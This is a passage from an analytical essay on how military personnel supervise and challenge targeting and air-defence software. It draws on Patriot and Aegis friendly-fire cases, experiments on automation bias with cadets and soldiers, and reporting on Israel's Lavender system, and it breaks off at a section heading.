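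After the standby arrangement had shown its flaw, the Army replaced it with Weapon Safe, a mode in which Patriot does not engage anything until an operator explicitly consents. This suited the conditions of 2003. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, summarises the Defense Science Board's finding that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few threats, the board saw no need for a mostly automatic system. A mass missile attack would bring many more threats, and Hawley himself accepts that operators who had to approve every shot could be overwhelmed.

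Weapon Safe would have prevented the accidental launch at White's jet, but it can't make an operator's consent meaningful. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a human confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Training proved much harder to change than software. When the Army tested an upgraded Patriot in 2006, it added a larger command team because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the required performance, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team felt enormous pressure to approve the upgrade and leave the problems for later. This was easier to do because the Army's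 independent evaluator could hold up a release until the programme manager produced a plan to fix faulty equipment, but believed it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training.

The laboratory then worked with the Air Defense School on a trial course that used deliberate practice, in which expert instructors closely supervised trainees and corrected them as they practised. The trial went well, and units could then acquire the extra training equipment. But there was little follow-up on the method, which the researchers considered the most important part. The Pentagon's director of operational testing later said that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

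By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, and instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the system's identifications. But courses had not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Why crews did not become experts

Querying a system is useful only if the operator has enough experience to make sense of the answer, and the Army's personnel practices kept interrupting that experience. Patriot's branch tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and after the 1991 war the Army reduced both the experience of its crews and their training. Hawley's team found the units "very turbulent places" in terms of personnel. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explained some of the turnover, but much of it came from a personnel system that routinely moved people on before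 they had mastered the job.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, compared how long it took to qualify for three similar jobs:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | 8 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | at least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

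Research on expertise suggests that a complex job takes at least about 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Enlisted US operators needed about nine months of training, and more than half of their initial course covered maintenance. Israeli operators had to pass periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty. The comparison doesn't include error rates, so it cannot show that Israeli crews were better at catching a wrong identification. The researchers offer it as a reason to reconsider training time and don't claim it proves how long training should take.

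Operators need experience to challenge a system because they have to know when to distrust it. Hawley and colleagues want crews to "walk a fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust". They recommend that the Army test a system until it fails, find out why, and tell operators which situations are likely to fool it. With this training, a Patriot crew in 2003 would have learned that the software could mistake a descending aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and practised what to do about it. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators can always judge correctly when to distrust the system.

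A supervisor's experience probably also affects their standing, although the Patriot studies did not measure it. A lieutenant with eight months' training may have little evidence beyond a feeling when disputing a track that two batteries and a command post have confirmed, while one with three years in the job can cite the last time the software made the same mistake.

### What the Navy's Aegis system adds

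Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the system the US Navy uses to defend its ships, to argue that the Army's approach was a choice. They found the two systems' modes nearly identical. Both let people identify objects manually or leave it to software, and both can fire without a human command, though a person can stop them. But Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy preferred people to decide. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify each object. A Navy training manual also warned them that the identification equipment might not be working.

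The comparison is convincing evidence that the technology did not force the Army to teach deference, but much weaker evidence that the Navy's approach catches more errors. The Navy manual dates from 1991, and later in the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, it requires sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. The crew that shot down the Tornado acted on much the same reasoning. The manual also calls for sailors to train until their actions are "almost second nature", which sounds a lot like drill. Ships and truck-mounted batteries differ in crew size and mission, and the study gives no error rate for either system. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread correct information from the system.

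A more recent case, from December 2024, weakens the comparison further. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces, who were attacking the carrier's group that night. The ship's equipment for telling friend from foe had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was down.

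The cruiser's captain decided to fire with a full team around him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is a naval term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Investigators found that the captain had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

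Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes a similar failure in the wider strike group. The group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as a missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have helped the second jet.

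Training was part of the explanation here too. Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One official complained that their joint exercise lasted just two days, too short to find out that something didn't work and try something else. The shootdown shows that a navy can leave the decision to people and still fail to prepare them to correct one another, though a single case in heavy combat can't show whether Aegis crews err more or less often than Patriot crews.

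### What officers practise now

The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with 15 initiatives across its combat training, an official told reporters in December 2025. TWZ does not list them, so it is unclear whether watch teams now rehearse contradicting a captain or rejecting the system's identification of a target. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that a better assessment of the risks would have inspired "a questioning attitude". That is the right goal, but the remark does not explain how anyone would practise it. The queries that Patriot trainees learned to make by 2017 come closer to such practice, but they apply to one missile system, not to the newer software that recommends targets or routes.

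Recent proposals and policies for that software mostly state aims. The 2023 Political Declaration and Rondeaux both call for training, but neither they nor The Cove's draft procedures describe an officer course in which students practise overriding an AI recommendation. Such a course may exist without publicity, so anyone judging a force's oversight should ask to see the override exercise itself.

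A class about AI is a poor substitute for practice in disagreeing with it. Hawley and colleagues distinguish between teaching people about a task and teaching them to do it, and a lecture on automation bias only does the first. In their model, a scenario has to include a moment that calls for the skill, and an instructor has to explain immediately afterwards why the trainee's decision was good or bad. An officer course could, for instance, give a lieutenant ten routes, including a few with faults the software is known to produce and others that merely look strange. The lieutenant would have to argue against the faulty ones to an instructor playing an impatient commander. The faults would need to change between exercises, because trainees who keep meeting the same ones soon learn them as a drill.

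## Telling a sound challenge from a mistaken one

Officers who learn to disagree with software will sometimes do so when it is right, for example by halting a strike on a real missile launcher or rejecting a correct identification because it looks odd. But the outcome doesn't settle whether a challenge was sound. A challenge is sound if it rests on a real reason to think the recommendation unreliable, given what the supervisor could have known at the time, and mistaken if the supervisor misread the evidence or had no such reason. An analyst has good reason to question a target whose only photograph is ten years old, even if a new photograph then shows the same barracks.

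Whether challenges improve a unit's decisions depends on how often supervisors doubt good recommendations as well as bad ones. Suppose a program makes 100 friend-or-enemy identifications and gets 90 right. A supervisor doubts half of the ten errors and one in ten of the correct answers, so five of the 14 doubts are right. If the unit reverses all 14 answers, it fixes five errors and adds nine, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. This happens more easily with better software, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reverse.

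The same numbers can lead to a different conclusion when the decision is whether to strike. Halting on every doubt would prevent five wrong strikes and postpone nine good ones. That is worth doing if a wrong strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a postponed good one, which is usually true of a strike on civilians. It may not be worth doing in air defence, where a needless halt can be fatal. A challenge that only prompts a quick check does less harm than a halt in either case, since the unit doesn't change course until it has checked.

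There is some evidence from outside the military that people can worsen the results of good software. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites research in which people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two did alone. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects full deference but sets out the argument for it, which is that if an adviser is reliably more accurate than you are, mixing in your own opinion tends to lower your accuracy. That argument is a serious one for any force that wants its supervisors to object more often.

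### The Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misidentified an aircraft that their equipment had identified correctly. The ship, one of the first to carry the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian vessels when the aircraft took off and appeared on its radar. Kahn and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of Aegis and Patriot, explain that the crew expected an attack because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending and fired, killing nearly 300 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655.

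Accounts differ on whether this was an override. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the crew rejected the system's output and substituted their own judgement. The 2024 study suggests, more cautiously, that the crew did not recognise what the system was showing them. This reading fits the reported facts better, since neither account describes a sailor arguing that Aegis was wrong. It also changes the remedy, because a crew that misreads good equipment needs someone to look again, rather than the lessons in reliability that would help a crew that distrusts it.

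In either version, a sailor could have checked the disputed point, whether the aircraft was climbing, by comparing two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart. The Vincennes is a strong warning against trusting human judgement under stress, but it doesn't show that supervisors should stay silent, because a sailor who had read the altitude correctly and had the power to halt the launch could have saved the airliner.

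### The case for deciding in advance

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks a last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he contrasts combat with work like traffic management, where people can see an error and revisit the decision. Soldiers have little time, poor information and often no way to undo their actions. Santoro therefore expects human correction to work worst where the stakes are highest, which is where most people want it.

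In Santoro's main example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They can infer very little from the colour, so they rely on how the van moves, when it appears, what it is near and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro disagrees with the many people who say that this kind of judgement has to stay with a person. He argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

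Santoro thinks the objection that combat is too varied for any model to learn also applies to soldiers. If extensive operational data can't prepare a model for a situation, he sees no reason to expect one tired person to handle it better.

Santoro then points out that every targeting decision trades the risk of missing a threat against the risk of attacking someone who poses none, and that no method can eliminate both. How much of each risk to accept is a question of law and policy, so commanders and officials should settle it before the fighting, and designers should build the answer into the system. Otherwise the balance depends on who is on duty. He would keep people at the front to watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the kinds of target it selects, but not to second-guess single decisions. He would extend accountability to engineers and procurement officers,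 using the distinctions that military justice already draws between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

Much of this is persuasive. Civilians' safety shouldn't depend on how cautious the sergeant on shift is. Lawyers can examine a written threshold before anyone is in danger, which they can't do with a sergeant's instincts. A rule made in advance can also help the supervisor, who can cite it instead of defending a personal opinion.

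The argument is weaker where the supervisor knows something the system does not. Santoro's argument concerns an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", but operators often know more. The school in Minab that a US missile struck in February 2026 had once stood inside the compound of an Iranian naval installation. A wall separated the two by 2016, and the school later had its own website. Air Force Times, citing CNN's sources, reports that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed the people who supplied the old data, and the Pentagon had not said whether AI helped to select the target. An analyst who searched for the site online could still have learned something the targeting data lacked.

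Santoro could rightly answer that a well-designed process would require a recent check of every target, but someone has to carry out the check and be able to hold the strike if the target fails it.

Prior design also depends on the system being better than the people it replaces. In Pentagon data from 2024, the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were right 84% of the time. If software is right in 60 of 100 cases, the supervisor in the earlier example would fix 20 errors and spoil six correct answers, raising accuracy to 74%. AI has improved quickly since 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate Maven is today. But they show that a force can't know whether overrides help until it has tested both its software and its people in the conditions they will face.

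A mistake made in advance also has wider effects than one made by a single operator. Every Patriot battery that used the overly broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles had the same weakness. Policy can also build in a high tolerance for error. Israel used an AI system called Lavender to help generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues attribute the way it was used to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted, and doubt early reports that blamed hurried operators. An operator who followed such a policy exactly would make no error by the standard of the system's design, however many civilians the policy put at risk.

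Santoro's monitors would also face the problem of standing. The first sign that a whole system is failing is usually a few strange outputs, and a monitor has to persuade someone that those outputs matter. The Patriot officer who wrote daily reports about false tracks in 2003 was doing almost exactly the job Santoro describes, but the rules of engagement did not change.

### Why some Ukrainian drone makers keep an operator

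Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds drones for the front line, told a reporter that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the Russians camouflage them. His company requires an operator's command for the final strike, partly to protect civilians. According to Air Force Times, every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter does the same.

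Matviyuk wants drone operators to do less and less, and thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden. His reasons for keeping a person involved are specific to the conditions, which makes them more useful than a general preference for human judgement. His company's rule is also a design decision made in advance, as Santoro recommends, but it requires a person at the moment of the strike.

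These manufacturers have a product to sell, and their views don't describe all of Ukraine's practice. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports that Ukrainian forces have used AI-enhanced drones against trucks, fuel tankers and trains up to 150 miles behind the front. This doesn't contradict Matviyuk, because a drone can use AI to navigate or follow a target without choosing it, but it shows that Ukraine's use of AI in strikes goes well beyond cautious trials.

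### The West Point experiment

The best evidence on whether future officers can tell good advice from bad comes from an experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. A course director emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit for taking part, and 236 completed the 12-minute survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had some university education and had taken part in an earlier survey in nine countries.

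Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had ten or seven seconds and could not see every feature clearly. After each answer, most participants received advice. The survey attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice and moved on.

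The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could confirm the answer by looking.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
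| Adjusted probability of following advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two measures of following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. For the adjusted figures, the researchers kept only the 870 rounds across both groups in which the AI was wrong. This roughly halves the denominator and so roughly doubles the rate. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and beliefs about it, and the gap between the groups remained. The adjusted rates have considerable uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

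The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. They seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, although the study describes them as a measure of algorithm aversion, limited to cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44% of all their rounds came with AI advice. Applying that share to the easier rounds gives almost exactly the 516 in the table. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected the advice. This probably happened often, since cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. The result doesn't prove that cadets reject nearly half of the good advice they get. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

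The result on wrong advice is more reliable, though its cause is uncertain. During practice, the civilians were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had less reason to stick to their answers, but the gap remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets knew more about AI and were less convinced that it is more accurate than people. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the matched civilians changed theirs about equally often for both. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching may explain this but say they can't prove it. The difference could also arise because West Point selects its cadets or because the civilians had answered three years earlier.

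The experiment's main limitation for studying standing is that each cadet worked alone. No commander was waiting, no superior had already accepted the advice, and nobody died because of a wrong answer. Cadets could keep their own answers with a click, without arguing with a captain. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice an error, the first of the four steps a challenge has to get through, but can't test whether objecting harms them. It also leaves out errors that people miss because the software raised no alert. The researchers suggest future team experiments to study what happens when a unit's procedures call for more trust in AI than its accuracy warrants.

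### The nine-country study behind it

Horowitz and Kahn had designed the aircraft task for a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching. The chance was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are most likely to rely too much on AI.

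The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. It counts changes from wrong to right along with changes from right to wrong, so someone who switches less isn't necessarily judging better. The study has more direct evidence that AI background can help people accept good advice. Among people who did badly in practice, those with more AI background were more likely to accept an algorithm's suggested correction to a wrong answer, and their accuracy rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. That is a reason to teach supervisors when to accept advice as well as when to refuse it.

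### Experiments in which soldiers discounted the software

Other recent experiments with military personnel found little sign of blind trust. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. There were 2,015 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). They were less willing to approve a strike based on information from software than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Giving participants more detailed information removed this difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

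Lower approval may not be a mistake, since refusing a strike because software recommended it is an error only if the software was at least as reliable as the officer would have been. Detail about the target changed participants' minds. Those without it had little basis for judgment except their opinion of AI.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment on decisions that had a right answer. The researchers showed 81 trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried correct labels like those an AI would produce, some carried incorrect ones, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference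 to how often trainees decided correctly, although the trainees had room to improve. In one set of films, they were much more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle.

The researchers told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them completely. A sample of 81 could also miss a small effect. Even so, people need to know when software fails, and a warning that it is fallible may instead teach them to disregard it.

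In surveys, more senior officers also trusted AI conditionally. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about imaginary AI systems with varying features. They trusted AI more if it was precise, had non-lethal uses, left people some control and came under international oversight. They also weighed the success of the mission against harm to soldiers and civilians. In *Trust but verify* (2024), he writes that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major rival. According to an article he wrote in November 2023, officers may also approve the use of AI-enhanced technologies they don't trust. So a commander shouldn't assume that officers who have accepted a new system believe its output.

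These surveys record what officers say about imaginary systems, not what they do with a real one. Like the experiments, they provide little evidence of what happens after an officer doubts a recommendation. None of the published accounts describes a participant trying to convince a sceptical superior, so a force can't use this research to show that its supervisors would speak up.

### Doubts that someone can check

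If people can be wrong in both directions, a commander needs some way to judge a doubt quickly without relying on how senior or confident the supervisor is. Lange, a philosopher in Munich, offers a useful starting point. He thinks people should by default defer to an AI system that is clearly more reliable than they are, but gives four grounds for holding back:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
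- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

Lange is writing about AI in general, but each ground has a military equivalent that a supervisor can state in one sentence and someone else can confirm. It helps to ask where the data came from and how old they are. If a supervisor says only "This target looks wrong," the commander has to choose between a person's instinct and a machine's recommendation. If the supervisor instead says "The latest image of this building is from before the wall went up," the commander can check the date. That makes the doubt much easier to accept, and also easier to dismiss if a newer image exists.

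A supervisor can also ask whether anyone has tested the system in the present conditions. If Maven's accuracy dropped below 30% in bad weather, snow over the target was a good reason to want a second look. Supervisors need the test results to make that judgment, which is why Hawley wanted operators to know which situations cause their equipment to make errors. The system's confidence score can't replace test results. In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence.

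A second sensor can settle many doubts if it couldn't be wrong for the same reason as the first. Parker's drone in Liptak's story met that condition because it observed the street directly, but the second Patriot battery that reported a missile in 2003 did not. Even independent sources can all be wrong, as Ramos found in Afghanistan, so a second sensor makes an error less likely but can't rule it out.

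Some sound doubts won't fit any of these forms. An experienced analyst may notice that something is off before being able to explain it, and Santoro is right that nobody can tell such a feeling from fatigue at the time. A unit can let an unexplained doubt trigger a check, if there is time, but not a reversal. It can also record how often such doubts prove justified, across the unit and for each kind of target. Without that record, people tend to remember the most embarrassing false alarms, and a few of these can damage a supervisor's reputation even if most of their doubts were sound.

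## Setting the time and the number of targets a supervisor must review

Checking whether a doubt is justified takes time, while new recommendations keep arriving. Suppose a targeting cell has to clear 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours, which is also how many targets US forces struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. Keeping ten reviewers on duty at all times requires at least 30 people on eight-hour shifts and provides 14,400 minutes of review time a day, or 14.4 minutes per recommendation. If two people must check every recommendation, each gets 7.2 minutes.

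Suppose one reviewer doubts a target and spends an extra 40 minutes finding out how old the photograph of the building is. In that time about 28 more recommendations arrive and the other nine reviewers clear 25, so the queue grows by nearly three. The cell has no spare time to clear this backlog, so it remains until somebody rushes a check or the cell misses its deadline.

The delay is small over a whole day, since the cell could recover the 40 minutes by taking 2.4 seconds off every review. But it is much easier to see in one person's figures, because each reviewer should finish about 33 recommendations in a shift and the one who made the query finishes 30 or 31. Anyone comparing the totals can see who was slow, but not whether the query prevented a wrong strike.

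Frequent queries are a burden. In the earlier example, a supervisor doubted 14 of every 100 identifications. At that rate, the cell would make 140 queries a day, which would take 5,600 minutes, more than a third of its time.

| Arrangement | Minutes per check |
|---|---|
| One reviewer per recommendation | 14.4 |
| Two reviewers per recommendation | 7.2 |
| One reviewer, with ten minutes' break each hour | 12.0 |
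| One reviewer, no breaks, 140 queries a day | 8.8 |
| Two reviewers, with breaks and 140 queries a day | 3.2 |

Even if reviewers took no breaks, the cell would need four more of them on duty at all times to make 140 queries and still spend 14.4 minutes on each recommendation. If a commander tells supervisors to question doubtful targets but neither adds staff nor shortens the list, they will have to rush their other reviews.

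AI also reduces the number of people in a targeting cell. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. One person busy with a query is 5% of a staff of twenty, compared with 0.05% of 2,000. A challenge is therefore probably more noticeable in the smaller cell, where fewer colleagues can take over the work.

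### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israeli intelligence officers have described far shorter checks during the war in Gaza. Abraham's investigation *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, drew on interviews with six anonymous officers who had used AI to generate targets. The Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

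For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not the wrong man. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate estimate of civilian casualties was still required before a strike.

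Several sources described checking only that a target was male, but the 20-second figure and the phrase "rubber stamp" seem to come from one officer talking about his own work. Later retellings made the evidence sound broader. For example, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes the 20-second figure to "intelligence officers".

B. also described constant pressure from superiors, who shouted "Bring us more targets". He said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the army lowered the threshold for attack. A lower threshold adds people the software rates as less likely to be operatives, so the share of errors probably rises and the reported 10% error rate becomes less reliable. B. recalled that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to mark police and civil defence workers.

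An officer who worked with the Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings as targets, described a similar incentive in an earlier +972 report. "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate," the officer said, as quoted by Common Dreams. Under that measure, every query lowers a reviewer's score. A query stands out more when the normal check is faster, because it displaces more reviews. A 40-minute query takes as long as fewer than three reviews of 14.4 minutes, but as long as 120 reviews of 20 seconds.

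But lack of time doesn't fully explain the 20-second check. Even a hundred checks would have taken B. only 33 minutes a day, though he presumably had other work. Strikes didn't always follow quickly either. Another source told Abraham that the army located a target at home at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved his family to another house, and two other families with children were in the building. Someone could have checked again during those seven hours. The officers' accounts suggest that the army had decided junior targets weren't worth the effort. One source defended that decision, saying that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but that for a junior militant the army had to accept the software's margin of error.

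That policy also weakened any challenge to a single target. According to one source, the protocol allowed officers to go ahead even if they were unsure about a particular person, because the results were statistically acceptable. An analyst who said "this may be the wrong man" would have been telling the commander about a risk the army had already accepted. To stop the strike, the analyst would have needed specific evidence about that man, which takes longer than 20 seconds to find.

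B. saw advantages in this approach because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly". He also said that the checks were more thorough at first, but became shorter once officers saw that Lavender was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Good early results can thus lead a unit to shorten its checks, which leaves less time to notice the remaining errors.

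### The military's denial and the dispute over the seconds

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told Abraham that its systems are "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination" and that an analyst must independently verify every target. In a public statement that The Washington Times (2024) quoted, it also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

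That broader denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham describes. The head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told the audience about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The claim about independent verification is harder to assess, because a rule requiring examinations doesn't show how thorough they were. The Conversation cites a Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence officer said that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

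The fullest account from another newsroom is *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. More than a dozen people familiar with the systems spoke to the Post, many of them anonymously. They said it took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel. At the start of the war, the army reduced the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that halving the work at the start of the war seemed acceptable in wartime, but "then they sometimes cut all the work," and that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

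Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. The range of three minutes to five hours shows that 20 seconds was not the norm everywhere. But the same investigation confirms that the male-only check existed, so it is better evidence that practice varied than that the early reports were wrong. The accounts largely agree that the cause was commanders' tolerance for error, since Abraham's sources describe commanders who knew the error rate and approved the lists anyway.

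Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock. If 100 were on duty at any time and only reviewed names, they could have spent 14.4 minutes on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list and finished in under four days. This is a rough estimate, because the soldiers had other work and the list kept changing, but it suggests that longer checks were possible if commanders had accepted a slower campaign or a shorter list.

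Later reporting adds detail but doesn't establish how long the checks lasted. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), found a similar gap between rule and practice in translation. The IDF says someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check machine translations of intercepted messages, but an intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect translations. Listening to the original recording took an extra step, of the kind people skip when they are short of time.

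The accounts also disagree about how long the male-only check remained in use. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save munitions. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, an interview about two years into the war, Abraham said the check was the only form of supervision for many months. No published record settles this. Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (October 2026) still relied on the original +972 report for the "rubber stamp" and the 10% error rate.

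Israel has continued to use AI to find people. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about a new classified platform that searches street cameras, payment systems and other sources for clues to the movements of Iranian leaders. A short list of leaders leaves far more time to review each name than a list of 37,000 suspected militants, although the length of a list doesn't show how much time reviewers took.

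### Analysts who had doubts

None of these accounts describes what happened to an analyst who refused to approve a Lavender target, though several people had doubts. One soldier told the Post he was stunned by how crudely his unit estimated the number of people in a building, because the method counted phones connected to a nearby mast and missed children without phones. Other soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people Lavender flagged were still active militants. Readers don't learn whether these soldiers raised their doubts with a superior or what happened if they did.

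Someone may have suffered despite that gap. Abraham said in the +972 interview that conversations with sources can last up to six hours, and that most of what they say is not published because the investigations focus on war crimes. Israel's military censor can also delete passages before publication. Describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, so the sources' anonymity doesn't show that they feared reprisal for doubting the software.

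The nearest evidence concerns people who resisted the policy of using AI. Three people told Dwoskin that Unit 8200, under Yossi Sariel and other intelligence leaders, cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. The removed leaders lost their posts in a reorganisation, not for rejecting a target, and nobody has published the reasons they were given.

Former commanders also said that the emphasis on technology eroded the unit's "culture of warning", which had allowed junior analysts to bypass their immediate bosses and brief senior commanders. Before the Hamas attack of October 2023, an experienced analyst who had uncovered the group's battle plans couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes warnings from a sergeant in Unit 8200, who may be the same analyst, and a lieutenant colonel's reply,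 "It sounds imaginary to me." Although the sergeant was warning about Hamas rather than challenging an AI output, the case shows that an intelligence unit can ignore a well-informed junior member without punishing anyone.

### Options that never reach the reviewer

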